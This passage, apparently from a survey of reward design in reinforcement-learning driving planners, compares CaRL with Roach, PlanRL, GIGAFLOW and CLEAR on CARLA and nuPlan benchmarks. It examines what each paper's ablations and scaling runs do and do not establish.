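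With Roach's reward and the large mini-batch, the car hardly drove on many routes. A stationary car in its lane has the right position and heading, and lacks only the points for speed. This local optimum is hard to leave because a policy that is still learning to drive can score lower than one that stands still. On a clear road, a stationary car gets 0 points per step. A car driving at 3 m/s, one metre from the centre line and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off course, gets 0.5 points for speed but loses 0.5 for position and 0.2 for heading, for a total of -0.2. By the end of training, the policy had started to accelerate but could not yet steer.

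Under CaRL's reward, the parked car also earns nothing, but the same clumsy driving earns a small positive amount. The policy therefore gains by moving, as long as it doesn't crash too often.

Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the gradient. The random variation in small mini-batches can move a policy out of a local optimum, and averaging over more samples removes much of that variation. They did not test this hypothesis.

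Another possibility is that training ended too soon. With the same total number of samples, a mini-batch four times as large allows a quarter as many updates, and a policy that had just begun to accelerate might have learned to steer with more. But results with CaRL's reward improved with equally few updates, so even on this explanation Roach's reward was slower to learn from.

### Parts of the reward that nobody tested separately

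The two rewards differ in many ways at once. CaRL's reward has a finite total, multiplies progress by penalties instead of adding terms, uses no rule-based planner and lets the car choose its lane. The experiment cannot show which of these matters. Both rewards end the episode when the car collides or runs a red light or stop sign, so that rule cannot explain the difference in results.

None of the paper's ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time, isolates the effect of the finite total reward, ending episodes or the terminal penalty *T*. For example, Jaeger and colleagues did not compare *T* = 1 with 0 or 10, or test deducting points and driving on instead of ending the episode. They describe the effect of the survival bonus in nuPlan but give no scores without it. Shi and colleagues reused the reward in CLEAR and varied the model's outputs and the amount of training,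 but not the reward.

The case for these design choices therefore rests on arithmetic and on observed failures, such as Roach waiting at green lights. This is decent evidence that the problems are real, but it doesn't show how many points each choice adds to the driving score.

### From 10 million to 300 million samples

Before the main training run, Jaeger and colleagues changed the network and its inputs. Most changes made little difference at 10 million samples. Using three passes over each batch instead of four raised the driving score from 38 to 40, and normalising the signals inside the network raised it to 42.

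The wider picture of the road, with the planned route visible only inside intersections, lowered the score from 41 to 31. The car hit fewer vehicles, 0.91 per kilometre instead of 1.41, but its route completion fell from 94% to 63%, largely because it took wrong turns. Jaeger and colleagues kept the new picture anyway, and more training recovered much of the loss:

| Samples | Mini-batch | Driving score | Route completion |
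|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,024 | 31 ± 7 | 63% |
| 300 million | 16,384 | 64 ± 2 | 82% |

The larger run took a week on a server with eight GPUs, and its score is an average over three training runs instead of five. The number of samples and the mini-batch size grew together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

However, the published settings imply about 29,000 network updates in the small run and 55,000 in the large one. The large run used thirty times the data but made less than twice as many updates, so most of the extra data went into making each update more accurate. Roach's reward had failed under a much smaller increase in data per update. But Jaeger and colleagues did not train a policy on Roach's reward with 300 million samples, so its performance at that scale is unknown.

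### CaRL against other planners

Jaeger and colleagues ran all the programs in their longest6 v2 comparison themselves, and retrained the three learned ones that they compared with CaRL:

| Program | How it learned | Driving score | Route completion | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
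| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

CaRL's lead over PlanT is about as large as the variation between CaRL's own training runs. The 42-point lead over Roach is real, but the reward directly explains only a small part of it. The Roach in this table used its original PPO settings and 10 million samples. Switching to settings commonly used for Atari games raised its score from 22 to 34. Changing the reward and the mini-batch size together then added 4 points. The other 26 came with the changes to the network, the wider view and the 300 million samples. The reward may be responsible for those too, if training at that scale is impossible without it, but nobody has compared the two rewards at that scale.

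Think2Drive's result is the least certain. Its developers have not released the code, and Jaeger and colleagues had to fill in several missing settings. Its score of 7 may partly reflect their reconstruction.

CaRL's advantage over Roach does not carry over to older versions of CARLA. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PlanRL*, kept Roach's reward but had the policy choose an acceleration and a sideways offset, which a planner turns into a path for the next second. They compared it with their own retrained Roach and with the policy that CaRL's developers released:

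| Test | Roach | CaRL | PlanRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 routes from the first leaderboard | 75 | 58 | 80 |
| Dense traffic, Town 1 | 84 | 62 | 95 |
| Dense traffic, Town 2 | 80 | 40 | 88 |

This isn't a fair test of the rewards, because Lim and colleagues trained Roach and PlanRL in the version of CARLA they used for testing, whereas CaRL had been trained in a later one. On the leaderboard routes, CaRL hit slightly fewer vehicles per kilometre than Roach but got stuck twelve times as often, as one might expect of a policy tested in a version of the simulator it wasn't trained in.

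The scores show that a reward that sums hand-tuned terms can train a good driver in simpler conditions. PlanRL needed at most 10 million samples, even though its reward function has no finite total and rewards the car for waiting at red lights.

### Using nuPlan's weights in the reward

In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues came closer to testing their principle directly. They trained a second policy with the version of the reward that adds separate terms with nuPlan's weights instead of multiplying progress by penalties. The closed-loop score rose by about 2.5 points in both traffic modes:

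| Measure | Usual reward, non-reactive | nuPlan weights, non-reactive | Usual reward, reactive | nuPlan weights, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop score | 91.25 | 93.87 | 90.60 | 93.12 |
| Progress | 94.4 | 96.1 | 91.3 | 93.6 |
| Time to collision | 92.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| Speed limit | 98.7 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Comfort | 89.1 | 97.1 | 88.6 | 97.1 |
| At-fault collisions | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

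With the new weights, CaRL became the first purely learned planner to beat the rule-based PDM-Closed, which scores 92.8 and 92.1, in both modes. But Jaeger and colleagues also doubled the training data from 500 million to a billion samples, and the mini-batch from 4,096 to 8,192. They did not train a planner with the usual reward for as long, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

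The pattern of the gains suggests that the reward contributed to them. Comfort improved most, and the usual reward gives too little weight to comfort. In nuPlan, where progress is worth at most 40 points, exceeding one comfort limit lowers the usual reward by at most 3.3 points, but it lowers the closed-loop score of an otherwise perfect drive by 12.5. The improvement in comfort accounts for about 1 of the 2.6 points gained in non-reactive traffic. Longer training alone could also have made the driving smoother, but then it would be odd that collisions hardly changed.

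A flawless drive earns the maximum under either reward, so even if the reward explains the whole gain, the experiment is not quite evidence for a shared optimum. The new weights mainly change how much each imperfection lowers the reward, which matters in nuPlan because a perfect score is usually unattainable. The experiment therefore supports matching the reward's ranking of imperfect drives more closely to the benchmark's, which is a stronger requirement than a shared optimum.

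The same kind of reward did worse in CARLA, where parking is an easy local optimum. In nuPlan the car is already moving when a scene starts, so even an untrained policy collects points for progress. Even at nuPlan's comfort limit of about 4 m/s², braking from 10 m/s to a stop takes 2.5 seconds and more than 12 metres.

Half of the training scenes also replay recorded vehicles that do not brake for the car. These vehicles can hit the car while it is still slowing down, or come close enough to a parked car to violate the time-to-collision test.

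A higher closed-loop score does not guarantee better driving in every respect. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) examined Plan-R1, a nuPlan planner trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement stage raised its score and progress but also its peak jerk. The comfort test is pass-or-fail, so higher jerk does not lower the score as long as the car stays within the test's limits.

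### GIGAFLOW's random weights

A designer can also avoid choosing one set of reward weights before training. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built GIGAFLOW, a fast simulator in which one network controls up to 150 road users at once. The policy practises against copies of itself, which is called self-play.

Each road user receives rewards for reaching its goal and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, traffic violations and harsh movements. The weights of these terms are random for each road user. The network gets these weights as an input, so it learns a range of driving styles, from cautious cars to a few that drive against the traffic. After training, the designer picks a style by setting the weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses the same method and selects a "careful-driver" setting for testing.

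GIGAFLOW's policy trained on a trillion samples, then drove in CARLA, nuPlan and a third simulator without training on any of these benchmarks. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive mode, compared with 93.1 for CaRL with nuPlan's weights, and *Mosaic* (2026) still treats it as the best learned planner there. CaRL needed a thousandth of the samples, but Jaeger and colleagues say the two require similar computation overall because GIGAFLOW simulates much faster. They suspect that GIGAFLOW needs so many samples partly because it learns many driving styles at once.

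One policy beat the specialists on both CARLA and nuPlan, which counts against the idea that a reward must share its optimum with the metric. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that the benchmarks contradict each other. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it and strongly rewards progress.

A likely explanation is that the policy made few mistakes, and an almost flawless drive scores well under any sensible metric. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

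Differences between the reward and the metric can greatly lower a weaker driver's score. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better policy scored 23 on the original longest6 benchmark, where GIGAFLOW scores 92. That version has slower traffic than longest6 v2, so CaRL's scores are not comparable. Per kilometre, the policy hit only 0.10 vehicles but ran 2.82 red lights and 0.64 stop signs.

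The reward contains no penalty for running a stop sign, because the map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. For red lights, Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 violations and found two causes:

- About 84% came from a difference in definitions. The reward penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that crossed the line earlier but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.
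- In the other 16%, the car drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where the reward has no penalty.

These mismatches explain most of the policy's loss in infraction factor, but not the whole gap to GIGAFLOW. The policy also completed only 67% of its routes, and it trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for GIGAFLOW.

Self-play itself may contribute little to GIGAFLOW's success. *DriveZero* (2026) let one policy control up to ten other vehicles as well as its own car and found no consistent advantage over training a single car. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play can produce driving conventions that people do not share, and that correcting them through reward engineering is brittle and laborious. The researchers add a small amount of human driving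 data instead.

### The same reward with camera images

CaRL, PDM-Lite and GIGAFLOW all get the positions of other road users directly from the simulator. In CLEAR, Shi and colleagues used CaRL's reward to train a model that has to recognise them in camera images. Reinforcement learning trained only a small network added after the imitation stage and left the large vision and language networks unchanged. The results on longest6 v2 again depended heavily on scale:

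| Training | Mini-batch | Driving score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | – | 18.4 | 21% |
| Plus 10 million samples | 256 | 12.7 | 17% |
| Plus 40 million samples | 1,024 | 25.3 | 33% |
| Plus 100 million samples | 4,096 | 39.9 | 47% |

After the smallest run, the model drove worse than it had before any reinforcement learning. After the largest, its score was more than double the original, and it finished a quarter of its routes successfully, up from none. If Shi and colleagues made the same number of passes over each batch, the largest run involved over a third fewer adjustments than the smallest. The benefit therefore seems to come from using more data for each adjustment, as with CaRL.

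In both projects, a reward with nearly the right optimum helped only once training was large enough to make progress towards it. Shi and colleagues trained CLEAR with only one reward, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement depends on it. They adopt the shared optimum from CaRL and leave open how to design a reward for a metric that has no global optimum.

On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, CLEAR scores 86.8. Several programs score about the same there but do much worse on longest6 v2, according to *LEAD* (2025):

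| Program | Training | Bench2Drive | longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 86.8 | 39.9 |
| HiP-AD | imitation | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | imitation | 85.1 | 22 |
| TFv5 | imitation | 83.5 | 23 |

Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Shi and colleagues measured 13.1 for SimLingo on longest6 v2, rather than 22. On Bench2Drive, Koran and colleagues report 87.0 for TransFuser++ with their collision-risk module, so CLEAR isn't the best camera-based program. They also report 97.0 for PDM-Lite, which has access to the simulator's own data. *LEAD* introduces TFv6, which outscores HiP-AD, SimLingo and TFv5 on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues don't include TFv6 in their comparison.

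CLEAR's Bench2Drive average also hides losses. One version of CLEAR uses the same underlying model as SimLingo, so the two differ mainly in the added reinforcement learning. This version had a higher success rate than SimLingo in overtaking (66% against 57%) and giving way (69% against 53%). Its success rate was lower in situations that test traffic signs (68% against 83%), although CaRL's reward ends the episode when a car runs a red light or a stop sign.
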